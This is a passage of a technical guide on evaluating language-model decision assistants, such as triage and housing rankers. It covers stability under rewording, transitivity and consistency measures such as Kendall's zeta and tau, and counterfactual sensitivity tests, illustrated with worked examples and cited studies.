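The distance $D$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a rewording moves patient B from (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) to (0.38, 0.44, 0.18). The distance is 0.08, and her top label is still urgent. If another rewording gives (0.42, 0.40, 0.18), only 0.04 from the previous distribution, her top label changes to immediate. The top label can change only if $D$ is at least half the gap between the two leading options. This threshold is 0.10 for patient B and more than 0.41 for patient A.

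Each of these measures can be an average over wordings or a worst case. The worst-case flip rate counts a case as unstable if any rewording changes its decision. Suppose ten rewordings each change 5% of decisions. The worst-case rate is 5% if they all affect the same patients, $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ if the flips are independent, and 50% if each affects different patients. Because this rate can rise with the number of rewordings, it is hard to interpret without that number. The average suits nurses, who don't choose their words for effect. The worst case matters when someone can try many wordings, as the consultant with a thousand housing applications can.

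### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Many developers test a reworded prompt by checking whether accuracy has changed, which can miss a lot. Suppose an assistant classifies 100 cases as immediate or not, and gets 85 right with the original notes.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 79 | 6 |
| **Wrong before** | 6 | 9 |

The model gets 85 of 100 decisions right both before and after rewording, but 12% of its decisions change. Six go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The six patients whose decisions became wrong do not benefit from the corrections made for other patients.

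Chen and colleagues tested SecJev on 100 questions from each of 14 security tasks, such as spotting malicious network traffic, and rephrased each question once while leaving the evidence unchanged. Rephrasing changed 50 of the 9-billion-parameter model's 1,400 answers, but the number of correct answers fell by only one. Of the changed answers, 25 went from right to wrong, 24 went from wrong to right, and one went from one wrong option to another. Accuracy fell from 95% to 89% in one traffic task and rose from 88% to 95% in another, and these changes largely cancelled out in the total.

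Rephrasing left 95.4% to 98.4% of answers unchanged across the four sizes of SecJev, and shuffling the options of 500 questions left 97.4% to 98.8% unchanged. Chen and colleagues also reran the three smaller models one request at a time instead of in batches. All 163 of the changed pairs they checked gave the same results as before, so rounding differences between batches hadn't caused the changes.

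### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

A flip is a fault only if the two versions mean the same thing, and someone has to confirm that they do. A lung specialist might see a difference between the two notes about patient B, "inhaler has not helped" and "no relief from own inhaler", even though they look interchangeable. The specialist might take the second to suggest that she hasn't yet had the hospital's stronger treatment, which would make her less worrying than a patient still wheezing after it. If that reading is right, the second note should get a lower score.

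Ge and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. Besides describing gambles in percentages, they presented them as lists of past payoffs. Their example pairs a 70% chance of \$100 with a history in which 15 of 20 rounds paid \$100. The same gamble could easily have produced that history, but someone who saw only the history would estimate the chance at 75%. A model that chooses differently between the two versions may therefore be responding sensibly to different information.

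Language models can write and check paraphrases much faster than people, but the checking model may overlook the same differences in meaning as the model under test. Chandak and colleagues used GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, to divide their cases into parts for rewording. They do not describe any human check of the paraphrases. At the strongest setting, they aimed to replace every word of a phrase, which makes an accidental change of meaning fairly likely and could inflate the flip rate.

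It would be better to have two people from the field judge each pair separately. They shouldn't see the model's answers, because they may be tempted to find a difference in meaning wherever the model changed its answer. The tester can include some pairs that do differ in substance, to check that the judges notice, and should report how many pairs the judges rejected. Even experts won't settle every case. When eight physicians labelled which values each option in the clinical dilemmas promoted or violated, two physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time.

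### Clinical dilemmas and moral verdicts

Chandak and colleagues' rewording test is valuable because it includes both a retest and a control in which the facts change. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 50 dilemmas. In each dilemma they identified the phrases that carry a value, such as a patient's wish to avoid a treatment, and reworded one phrase at a time, at five strengths from 20% to 100% of its words. They ran each version ten times at temperature 1. At every strength, on average fewer than 9% of runs departed from the majority answer, compared with 3% in the retest.

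The control reversed the phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Departures rose to 23%, which rules out the possibility that flip rates were low because the models ignored those phrases altogether. It doesn't show that 23% is the right amount. Every dilemma involves at least two values, so a recommendation can reasonably stay the same when one is reversed, and the experiment has no independent standard for which recommendations should have changed.

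The study also describes the flip rates under paraphrase as statistically indistinguishable from the retest baseline. This is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares ranks. If most cases never flip in either condition, a few that flip often can raise the average considerably while hardly affecting the ranks. An average flip rate of several per cent could come from slight instability in every case or from a few cases that are close to a coin toss. A hospital would want to know which, because it could send a few unstable cases to a doctor.

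Madur's paraphrase test covers moral verdicts but is too small to rank models. It has ten pairs of scenarios, which Madur wrote without independent validation. Each of the five models gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without reasoning. A model with a true flip rate of 20% would show no flips in ten pairs about 11% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine with reasoning on, which could easily be chance.

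Across the full set of scenarios, switching reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% of cases for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so these percentages don't show which model is steadiest under equal conditions.

### Why the results differ

Larger models are often more stable, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. Delaunay's results show how often five single-pass models changed their answers under four kinds of interference. One kind was typos, which affected 20% of the longer content words in one dataset of short logical inferences.

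| Model | Typos | Shuffled options | Second question added: multiple-choice answer | Second question added: yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1, 0.8 billion | 17% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| Tev1, 4 billion | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nimble, 9 billion | 5.0% | 0.7% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash, 9 billion | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Clef, 27 billion | – | – | 0.4% | 16.9% |

Larger models are less affected by typos and shuffling, but not consistently less affected by added questions. When questions were added, the 27-billion-parameter model, which Delaunay tested on only 450 texts, changed 16.9% of its yes/no answers. This was more than either 9-billion-parameter model, but less than the smallest model, which changed 22.4% on a set of the same size. All five models descend from the same series of language models, so their later training probably explains the difference. In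 SecJev, too, the 4-billion-parameter model was steadier under rephrasing than the 9-billion-parameter one.

The task matters at least as much. If every case has one right answer, each flip involves at least one error, so a model with an average error rate of $e$ over two wordings can't flip on more than $2e$ of the cases. SecJev's 9-billion-parameter model got 100% and 97% right under two wordings of a task that required applying a stated voting rule, so at most 3% of its answers there could have changed. When it had to detect manipulated messages between vehicles, it got only 69% and 68% right, and 23% of its answers changed. People also find such tasks harder. Two reviewers of SecJev's data agreed on all 180 questions that involved rules or plain text, but on only 81 of 100 that required inferring a hidden label from measurements.

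This limit doesn't apply to clinical dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer. A model can be stable on them only if it has firm priorities of its own, whether or not those priorities are good.

How a decision is read from the model affects what a test can detect. A single-pass model that returns identical numbers for identical input has no retest noise, and a tester can see from its probabilities when a case is close to flipping. Written reasoning adds random variation, but it can also remove instability when the model can calculate the answer. This may be why reasoning models did so well on the gambles, where the expected value is the same in either order. Moral scenarios offer no such calculation, and Madur's few pairs show no gain from reasoning.

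The form of the requested answer can also affect the decision. Chandak and colleagues collected free text in their main experiment because they suspected that a structured format might alter the decision, but their rewording test used a structured format. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models chose differently when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. A developer who adds "explain your choice" to a prompt that has passed a stability test should therefore run the test again.

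## Whether many judgements add up to one ranking

An assistant can pass every stability test and still give circular answers, such as ranking A ahead of C, C ahead of B, and B ahead of A. Stability tests miss this because they compare answers about the same case, so a test of coherence has to compare answers to different questions.

### What a ranking requires

Write $x \succsim y$ for the judgement that patient $x$ is at least as urgent as patient $y$. A set of judgements is *complete* if it covers every pair, so that $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$ holds (or both, if the two tie). It is transitive if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ always come with $x \succsim z$. Judgements with both properties form a *weak order*, which is a ranking that may contain ties, and some score $u$ then reproduces all of them:

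$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)$$

No formula that gives each patient a score can reproduce circular judgements, however complicated it is. Most prompts require a choice between two patients, which enforces completeness, so transitivity is the property left to test.

A further requirement, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that the order of two patients doesn't depend on who else is waiting. If a child with a fever arrives, B and C may both move back a place, but they shouldn't swap. Some exceptions are reasonable. For example, a doctor can learn something about the first two patients from a third who has the same cramps after eating at the same restaurant.

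Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested whether removing one option changes how models order the rest. They had models rank the four answers to exam questions, with and without one of the answers, and scored how similar the two orderings of the other three were, with 1 for no change. GPT-4o scored about 0.80 when the missing answer was a wrong one and 0.66 when it was the right one. The lower score isn't surprising, because a model without the right answer has to rank three wrong ones, and exam questions rarely give a reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. The models tested are long out of date, but the same test would work on a triage queue.

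### Counting the circles

The orders A–C–B, C–B–A and B–A–C each contradict exactly one answer in the circle of A, C and B. Every patient comes first in one of these orders and last in another, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the result.

With more patients, some answers usually fit together and others don't. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure of how far a judge's comparisons are from a ranking, which Pokharel and colleagues apply to language models. Add two people to the queue, a man with a deep cut on his hand (D) and the child with a fever (E), and suppose the assistant answers all ten comparisons as follows:

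- A goes ahead of everyone.
- C goes ahead of B and D.
- B goes ahead of D and E.
- D goes ahead of E.
- E goes ahead of C.

The numbers of wins are 4 for A, 2 each for B and C, and 1 each for D and E.

In a group of three without a circle, exactly one patient beats the other two. In a circular group, nobody does. A patient with $s_i$ wins beats both others in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ groups, one for each pair of patients they beat. Subtracting all of these from the total number of groups leaves the circular ones:

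$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2} = 10 - (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2$$

They are C–B–E and C–D–E. Circles are most numerous when the wins are spread as evenly as possible, which gives a maximum of

$$T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even.} \end{cases}$$

For five patients this is 5. The *coefficient of consistency* is

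$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}} = 1 - \frac{2}{5} = 0.6,$$

where 1 means no circles and 0 means as many as possible.

A hospital learns little from $\zeta$ on a handful of patients, because random answers often score 0.6 or more. If a judge flips a coin for each of the three comparisons among three patients, two of the eight possible outcomes are circles. With five patients, this judge gets an average $T$ of 2.5 and an average $\zeta$ of 0.5, and 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers give a $\zeta$ of 0.6 or more. With 500 patients, the judge's average $\zeta$ falls to nearly zero.

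The *inconsistency rate* $r$, the share of all groups of three that are circular, is easier to interpret. It is 2 in 10, or 20%, in the example, and

$$\zeta = 1 - r \cdot \frac{\binom{n}{3}}{T_{\max}}.$$

The fraction on the right is 2 for five patients and approaches 4 as their number grows. In a queue of several hundred, a $\zeta$ of 0.90 therefore means about 2.5% of the groups are circular.

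Both circles in the example depend on the answer that puts the child ahead of C. Choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions would overrule that answer and give A, C, B, D, E. Counting wins ties B and C, and if ties are broken alphabetically, B comes second even though the assistant preferred C to B. Counting wins also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without the child, C has two wins and B has one. Adding the child ties them, although the assistant's judgement of B against C hasn't changed.

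### Agreement between two runs

A hospital also needs to know whether it would get the same queue if it ran the whole procedure again. *Kendall's τ* compares two rankings by counting the pairs that they put in the same order (concordant) and in opposite orders (discordant):

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two runs on five patients differ only in swapping B and C, $\tau$ is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 90%.

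Pokharel and colleagues describe two artificial judges that show that $\tau$ and $\zeta$ are independent. The first shuffles the patients at random before each run and answers every comparison from that order. Its answers never contain a circle, so $\zeta$ is 1, but two runs agree on average no more than they would by chance, so $\tau$ averages 0. The second always gives the same circular answers. For three patients its $\zeta$ is 0, but a fixed tie-breaking rule turns those answers into the same queue every time, so $\tau$ is 1.

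Pokharel and colleagues tested where language models fall between these extremes by having three small models compare pairs of homeless households in St. Louis and pairs of emergency patients in Boston. Each of two runs covered a separate random sample of 40% of the pairs. They estimated $\zeta$ from the groups of three whose pairs were all in the sample.

| Cases | ζ: Llama | ζ: DeepSeek | ζ: Qwen | τ: Llama | τ: DeepSeek | τ: Qwen |
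|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 homeless young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| 698 homeless families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest $\zeta$ and Qwen the highest $\tau$ in all three groups and in a fourth group of 325 single adults. A hospital or agency that used only one of the measures would therefore choose a different model depending on which it used. Llama's lead on $\zeta$ is clear, while Qwen's lead on $\tau$ is substantial for families but tiny for the young people and the emergency patients, and each value comes from a single pair of runs. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are well behind current ones, so their scores are little guide to what a hospital would buy today.

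Because the two runs used different pairs, $\tau$ also depends on how many pairs the program samples. In a simulation with 30 items and a $\zeta$ of about 0.86, $\tau$ was roughly 0.55 when each run sampled 20% of the pairs and rose steadily with larger samples, while the estimate of $\zeta$ stayed the same on average. Pokharel and colleagues therefore advise comparing all 435 pairs among 30 cases first. More comparisons should help if $\zeta$ is high but $\tau$ is low, but they won't resolve the conflicts between judgements that a low $\zeta$ indicates.

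They also conclude, less convincingly, that language models' errors don't have the structure assumed in a standard model of noisy comparisons. In that model, the inconsistency rate falls quickly as the number of cases grows, because most added pairs are far apart and easy to judge, whereas the rate they measured stayed about constant. But they made the smaller sets by drawing cases at random from the larger ones. Drawing three random cases from a random subset is equivalent to drawing three from the whole set, so the expected rate would be constant for any judge.

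### Transitivity with probabilities

Both measures treat a 51% preference for one patient the same as a 99% preference. If the readout gives probabilities, a tester can use them but must then define transitivity for a judge whose answers vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three definitions. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$.

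The most lenient definition requires one ranking such that $P_{xy} \ge 0.5$ whenever $x$ stands above $y$. A stricter version, for decisive judges, raises the threshold to 0.9. The remaining definition, the general random utility model, allows several rankings. It assumes that the judge draws a complete ranking at random for each comparison and answers according to it. Every ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$, so the probabilities must satisfy

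$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

A judge can meet the lenient definition without being a mixture of rankings. Suppose the assistant always puts A ahead of C and C ahead of B, but chooses A over B only half the time. The single order A–C–B fits at the 0.5 threshold. No mixture fits, because every ranking in it would have to put A ahead of B.

Conversely, pairwise answers can form a circle even when every ranking behind them is coherent. Suppose that for each question the assistant draws one of the orders A–C–B, C–B–A and B–A–C with equal probability. It then ranks A above C, C above B, and B above A with probability 2/3 each, and no single ranking fits all three preferences. If the program asks about each pair separately, the answers form a circle a third of the time.

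Wasson and colleagues applied the definitions to moral judgements. They took seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm, and wrote one-sentence descriptions of violations of each, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon or a woman throwing her cat across the room for scratching the furniture. Five models had to say which of two situations was worse. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly and ran all the models without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

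A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets at the lenient threshold. Only 8 sets met the decisive standard, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets.

The answers formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, which is far better than chance, since only 5,040 (0.24%) of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 comparisons form one. A single circle is enough to fail a set, and according to the results for each set, 15 of the 24 failures contain only one circle among 35 groups of three. With seven options, one circle gives a $\zeta$ of 0.93, which is higher than any model's score on the emergency patients. The mixture test can also fail on small deviations. A judge with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 is very decisive but fails the test, because $0.99 + 0.99 - 0.95 = 1.03$ is above the limit. Llama 4's one decisive set failed the mixture test.

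Presentation order has a more serious effect. Swapping the two situations in every pair changed the ranking, or the circles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second-mildest. A test must include this swap because order alone can produce a perfect ranking. If a judge always picks the patient who comes first in the prompt, and the notes always appear in order of arrival, the result is a ranking by arrival time with a $\zeta$ of 1. Swapping every pair reverses that ranking.

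### What averaging can create

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before looking for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets of answers for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. None of Gemini's 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture.

An average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture, so averaging sets of probabilities that pass the mixture test always gives a set that passes. But sets that fail in different directions can also average to one that passes. For example, if a judge always picks the first-named patient, averaging over both orders makes every probability 0.5, which an equal mixture of all rankings fits perfectly.

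When sets of pairwise probabilities each fit a single ranking, their average may or may not fit one. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz})$ is (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) in one set and (0.2, 0.9, 0) in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), is circular.

The paper states that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. This holds for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears in two of its 12 sets, once in each presentation order at the fourth severity level. Averaging over the two orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for one position, and the result may be a better estimate of how the model responds to the content. But it is misleading as a description of single answers, which still contain the position effect.

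### One ordering or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines whether circular answers are just noise around one ranking. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

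Their test uses a stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose every city has one score and the model adds independent noise before comparing. If it picks New York over Chicago 90% of the time and Chicago over Denver 70% of the time, it should pick New York over Denver at least 90% of the time. In symbols,

$$P_{xz} \ge \max(P_{xy}, P_{yz}) \quad \text{whenever } P_{xy}, P_{yz} \ge 0.5.$$

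For nearly all models and tasks, Chawla and colleagues found violations larger than a single noisy ranking could plausibly produce, including when they kept the wording and order fixed.

They then fitted a model with several rankings. It picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, guesses with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise compares the scores $\theta$ that the ranking gives to the two items:

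$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

A weighted mix of several rankings usually predicted the answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, Denver was 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%.

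These results, in which a test rejects every possible single ranking, seem to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or competing policies, and fitted one utility scale per model and topic. The 28 scales predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and none predicted less than 88.9%.

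Both can be true because accuracy measures how many choices a ranking gets right, while the test checks whether the errors could be noise. Suppose a model always puts 49 of 50 cities in the same order but places the remaining city third on some runs and 41st on others. That city appears in 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so a single ranking predicts at least 96% of the choices. With enough repetitions, a test will still reject any single ranking, because the errors all involve the same city. DeepSeek's answers look somewhat like this. On average, 5.7% of its groups of three cities violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 13.8% of the groups that included Denver. The two studies also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

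In triage, a single ranking may therefore summarise most comparisons well and still be unreliable for particular patients. A hospital should find out which patients these are, since an overall accuracy of 94% doesn't identify them.

The evidence against a single ranking is stronger than the evidence for several. One component was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over eight combinations of wording and order, and this pooling makes a mixture easier to fit because it averages the answers. That may partly explain why mixtures fitted their data well but fitted only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several rankings.

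### From choices to other behaviour

A utility scale that predicts choices well may not predict anything else. Zhou and Ackerman told the same seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Three language models then judged the two texts without knowing which was which.

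The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so there was no detectable effect. The tasks left room for better work, since text written with an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against text from the same prompt without it. A coherent ranking of outcomes thus lets a developer predict how a model will answer more questions of the same kind, but the developer has to test any other use separately.

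### When the amounts have to agree

A ranking gives only the order of the options, but some decision models also return amounts, such as a price or a risk score. To be coherent, these models must give amounts that agree across different kinds of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) call this self-consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and test it with prices, because a dollar should mean the same in every question.

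Their models read a description of what a traveller or tenant wants and answer two kinds of question. One asks for the most that this person would pay for an item, such as a flight. The other shows two items with listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If $U(x)$ is the value of item $x$ in dollars and $p$ its listed price, the person gains $U(x) - p$ by buying it. The price change for a second item $y$ at price $q$ should therefore be

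$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to \$350 for a flight listed at \$300, and up to \$500 for one listed at \$400. The gains are \$50 and \$100, so the second flight could cost \$50 more before the traveller became indifferent. If the model instead estimates that the second flight would have to cost \$20 less, the two results differ by \$70, or 20% of the average listed price, and favour different flights.

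That comparison, between a direct answer and the difference of two separate valuations, is one of two local tests. The other compares a direct answer with a sum of smaller steps. If moving from the first flight to a third is worth \$30 and from the third to the second is worth \$20, moving straight from the first to the second should be worth \$50. A global test looks for the dollar values that come closest to reproducing all the average answers at once. It minimises

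$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c=1}^{Q}\bigl(\bar{Y}_c - m_c(U)\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average answer to question $c$, $m_c(U)$ is the answer that the values $U$ imply, and $Q$ is the number of questions. Each item can have any value, so a failure can't come from a badly chosen formula for what makes a flight attractive.

Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. The questions fell into nine groups, one for each combination of product and customer description. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a fit for four. The remaining error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of listed prices for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the fewest rejections despite having the largest error on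 hotels, probably because its answers varied more from call to call, which makes real disagreement harder to detect.

Depending on the model, direct answers differed significantly from separate valuations in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and from sums of steps in 6% to 69%. Most of these differences didn't change the choice. Direct answers and separate valuations clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, and direct answers and sums of steps did so in at most about 4%. The differences therefore matter much less to a developer who only needs to know which offer is better than to one who uses the dollar amounts.

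The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the buyer at every price. A traveller with a firm \$400 budget might value a flight at \$500 when comparing it with another and still refuse to pay more than \$400 for it, so some mismatch could be reasonable. The experiment also used only one wording for each kind of question and had no human comparison, and people's stated prices are known to shift with how they are asked. The experiment can't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the customer wants.

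Triage has no unit as convenient as the dollar, but a hospital can run a simpler version of the check by scoring each patient separately, asking the assistant to compare the same patients in pairs, and counting how often the patient with the higher score loses.

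## Sensitivity to changes that matter

An assistant that ranked patients alphabetically by surname would pass every test of stability and coherence. Rewording a note wouldn't change the order, and the order could never be circular. But the assistant would rank a patient in shock last if his surname came last in the alphabet. To detect this flaw, a tester has to change the facts of a case and check that the answer changes as it should.

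### Four demands

The output should change when a relevant fact changes, in the right direction and by an appropriate amount. It should not change in response to irrelevant facts, or to facts that the decision is not allowed to use, such as race. A model can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, if the assistant rates patient A less urgent as his blood pressure falls, it responds to a relevant fact but in the wrong direction.

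Each demand needs a written statement of the expected result before the test. Any triage nurse can say that a fall in systolic pressure (the first number in a blood pressure reading) from 115 to 68 makes a patient more urgent, but few doctors would say exactly how much more. The direction of the change also needs care, because level 1 on the Emergency Severity Index is the most acute and level 5 the least, so a correct response to worse symptoms lowers the number.

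The statement of which changes should affect a decision can come from clinical guidelines and a panel of clinicians in triage, and from the agency's written policy in housing. Sometimes the law supplies it. American law allows statistical credit scoring systems to use an applicant's age but forbids them to count being 62 or older against the applicant. The model under test is a poor source, because a test based on the model's own answers can't reveal that those answers are wrong.

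Whether a fact is relevant can depend on the case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) holds that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the triage level unless they alter clinical severity or the available history. A patient who can't describe her symptoms in the nurse's language may be such an exception. Advance notice from an ambulance crew, a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home may legitimately raise the level. The audit therefore calls every change in level "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes without a clinical justification.

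### Changing one fact

The simplest test is a directional test like those in CheckList. The tester copies a note, changes one fact, and checks whether the score moves in the expected direction.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *DeVisE*, a test of how language models predict death and length of stay in intensive care. They took 1,001 patients' admission notes and generated 166,731 altered versions, each with a different age, gender, ethnicity or vital sign. Clinical guidelines supplied the expected directions. For systolic pressure, 90 to 119 is normal and has severity 0, the neighbouring bands (71 to 89 and 120 to 139) have severity 1, and anything further out has severity 2. If $s$ and $s'$ are the severities before and after the edit, and $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ the predicted risks, the response has the correct direction when

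$$\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}' - \hat{y}) = \operatorname{sign}(s' - s).$$

The eight models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionally they adjusted their predictions, and standard performance metrics hid these differences.

The bands also affect which responses count as correct. A reading of 125/80, which many people would call normal, falls in the "high" band. Readings of 68 and 40 both fall in the lowest band, so the correct response under the formula is the same for both, although a doctor would expect it to differ.

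If the score stays the same after an edit, the model may not be using the edited fact, or the other facts may already be enough to determine the score. Patient A's cold skin and arm pain could justify "immediate" at almost any blood pressure. The tester should repeat the edit in notes where that fact ought to be decisive. A change in the wrong direction is stronger evidence of a fault, but the edited note has to be plausible. Normal blood pressure in a man with cold, clammy skin might make a doctor doubt the reading. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also tested their edits on short template notes that contained only the variables under study, which removes most such conflicts.

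### A graded series

A series of small changes shows more than a single edit. Suppose the tester lowers patient A's blood pressure in four steps, and the assistant returns these probabilities for "immediate" (all but the last are invented):

| Blood pressure | 115/75 | 100/65 | 88/55 | 78/50 | 68/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "immediate" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The series has to start in the normal range, because very high pressure is also dangerous and the expected direction would reverse partway through.

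The response is *monotonic* if it never moves against the expected direction. This one fails, because the probability drops from 0.74 to 0.68 as the patient gets worse. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a measure that also reflects the size of such reversals. It compares the net movement $N$ between the two ends of the series with the total movement $T$ over all steps:

$$T = 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.22 = 0.47, \qquad N = 0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35$$

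Without noise, the ratio $N/T$ is 1 for a monotonic series, and here it is 0.74. If the numbers are shares of repeated runs, however, chance alone produces some reversals. The measure therefore subtracts from $T$ the excess movement $E$ that chance would produce on average if the true rate were the same at every step:

$$M = \frac{N}{T - E}$$

It sets $M$ to 1 when the observed excess, $T - N$, is no larger than $E$, the excess that chance would explain. With 100 independent runs per version, $E$ is about 0.16 and the observed excess is 0.12, so the series counts as monotonic. With 1,000 runs per version, $E$ falls to 0.05, so $M$ is 0.83 and the drop at 78/50 counts as a real fault.

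Because $N$ ignores the sign, $M$ is also 1 for an assistant that becomes steadily less concerned as the pressure falls, and for one that doesn't respond at all. $M$ has to be reported with the direction and size of the net movement.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a graded test to models' preferences. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. This produced 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with an alternative. A curve passed if the outcome's share of wins never fell from one version to the next.

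| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest model did no better than the middle one. The criterion is strict, since a curve that otherwise rises fails if it has one small dip. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 74.3% would correspond to a dip at about 5% of steps, and 41.3% to a dip at about 14%. Ajayi and colleagues therefore add two trend measures to distinguish between kinds of failure. The criterion is also lenient towards models that don't respond to changes. A model that always rejects the outcome passes because its curve is flat at zero.

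Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 judged which were clear enough to keep. A model therefore fails when it departs from an order that two other models and some human reviewers accepted.

These measures don't show whether the assistant responds by the right amount. Judging that requires an outside reference. Suppose 40% of a panel of doctors would call patient A "immediate" at a blood pressure of 115/75, and all of them would at 68/40. The panel's rate of "immediate" changes by 60 percentage points and the assistant's by 35. If the hospital has chosen the panel as its standard, the assistant responds too weakly.

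### Several facts at once

Single edits can't show how a model weighs one fact against another. A *factorial design* covers every combination of several facts. With two blood pressures and two descriptions of the skin, patient A has four versions. Suppose low pressure alone adds 0.7 to his urgency, cold skin alone adds 0.4, and both together add 1.25. The assistant then treats the combination as slightly worse than the sum of the two, 1.1, which would be sensible because together they suggest shock. A regression of the answers on the facts, using the same data, can show which fact drives the answers.

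Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where language models chose which of two patients should receive a single kidney. When the patients differed in only one respect, nearly all the models preferred the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models agreed less with people about family. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

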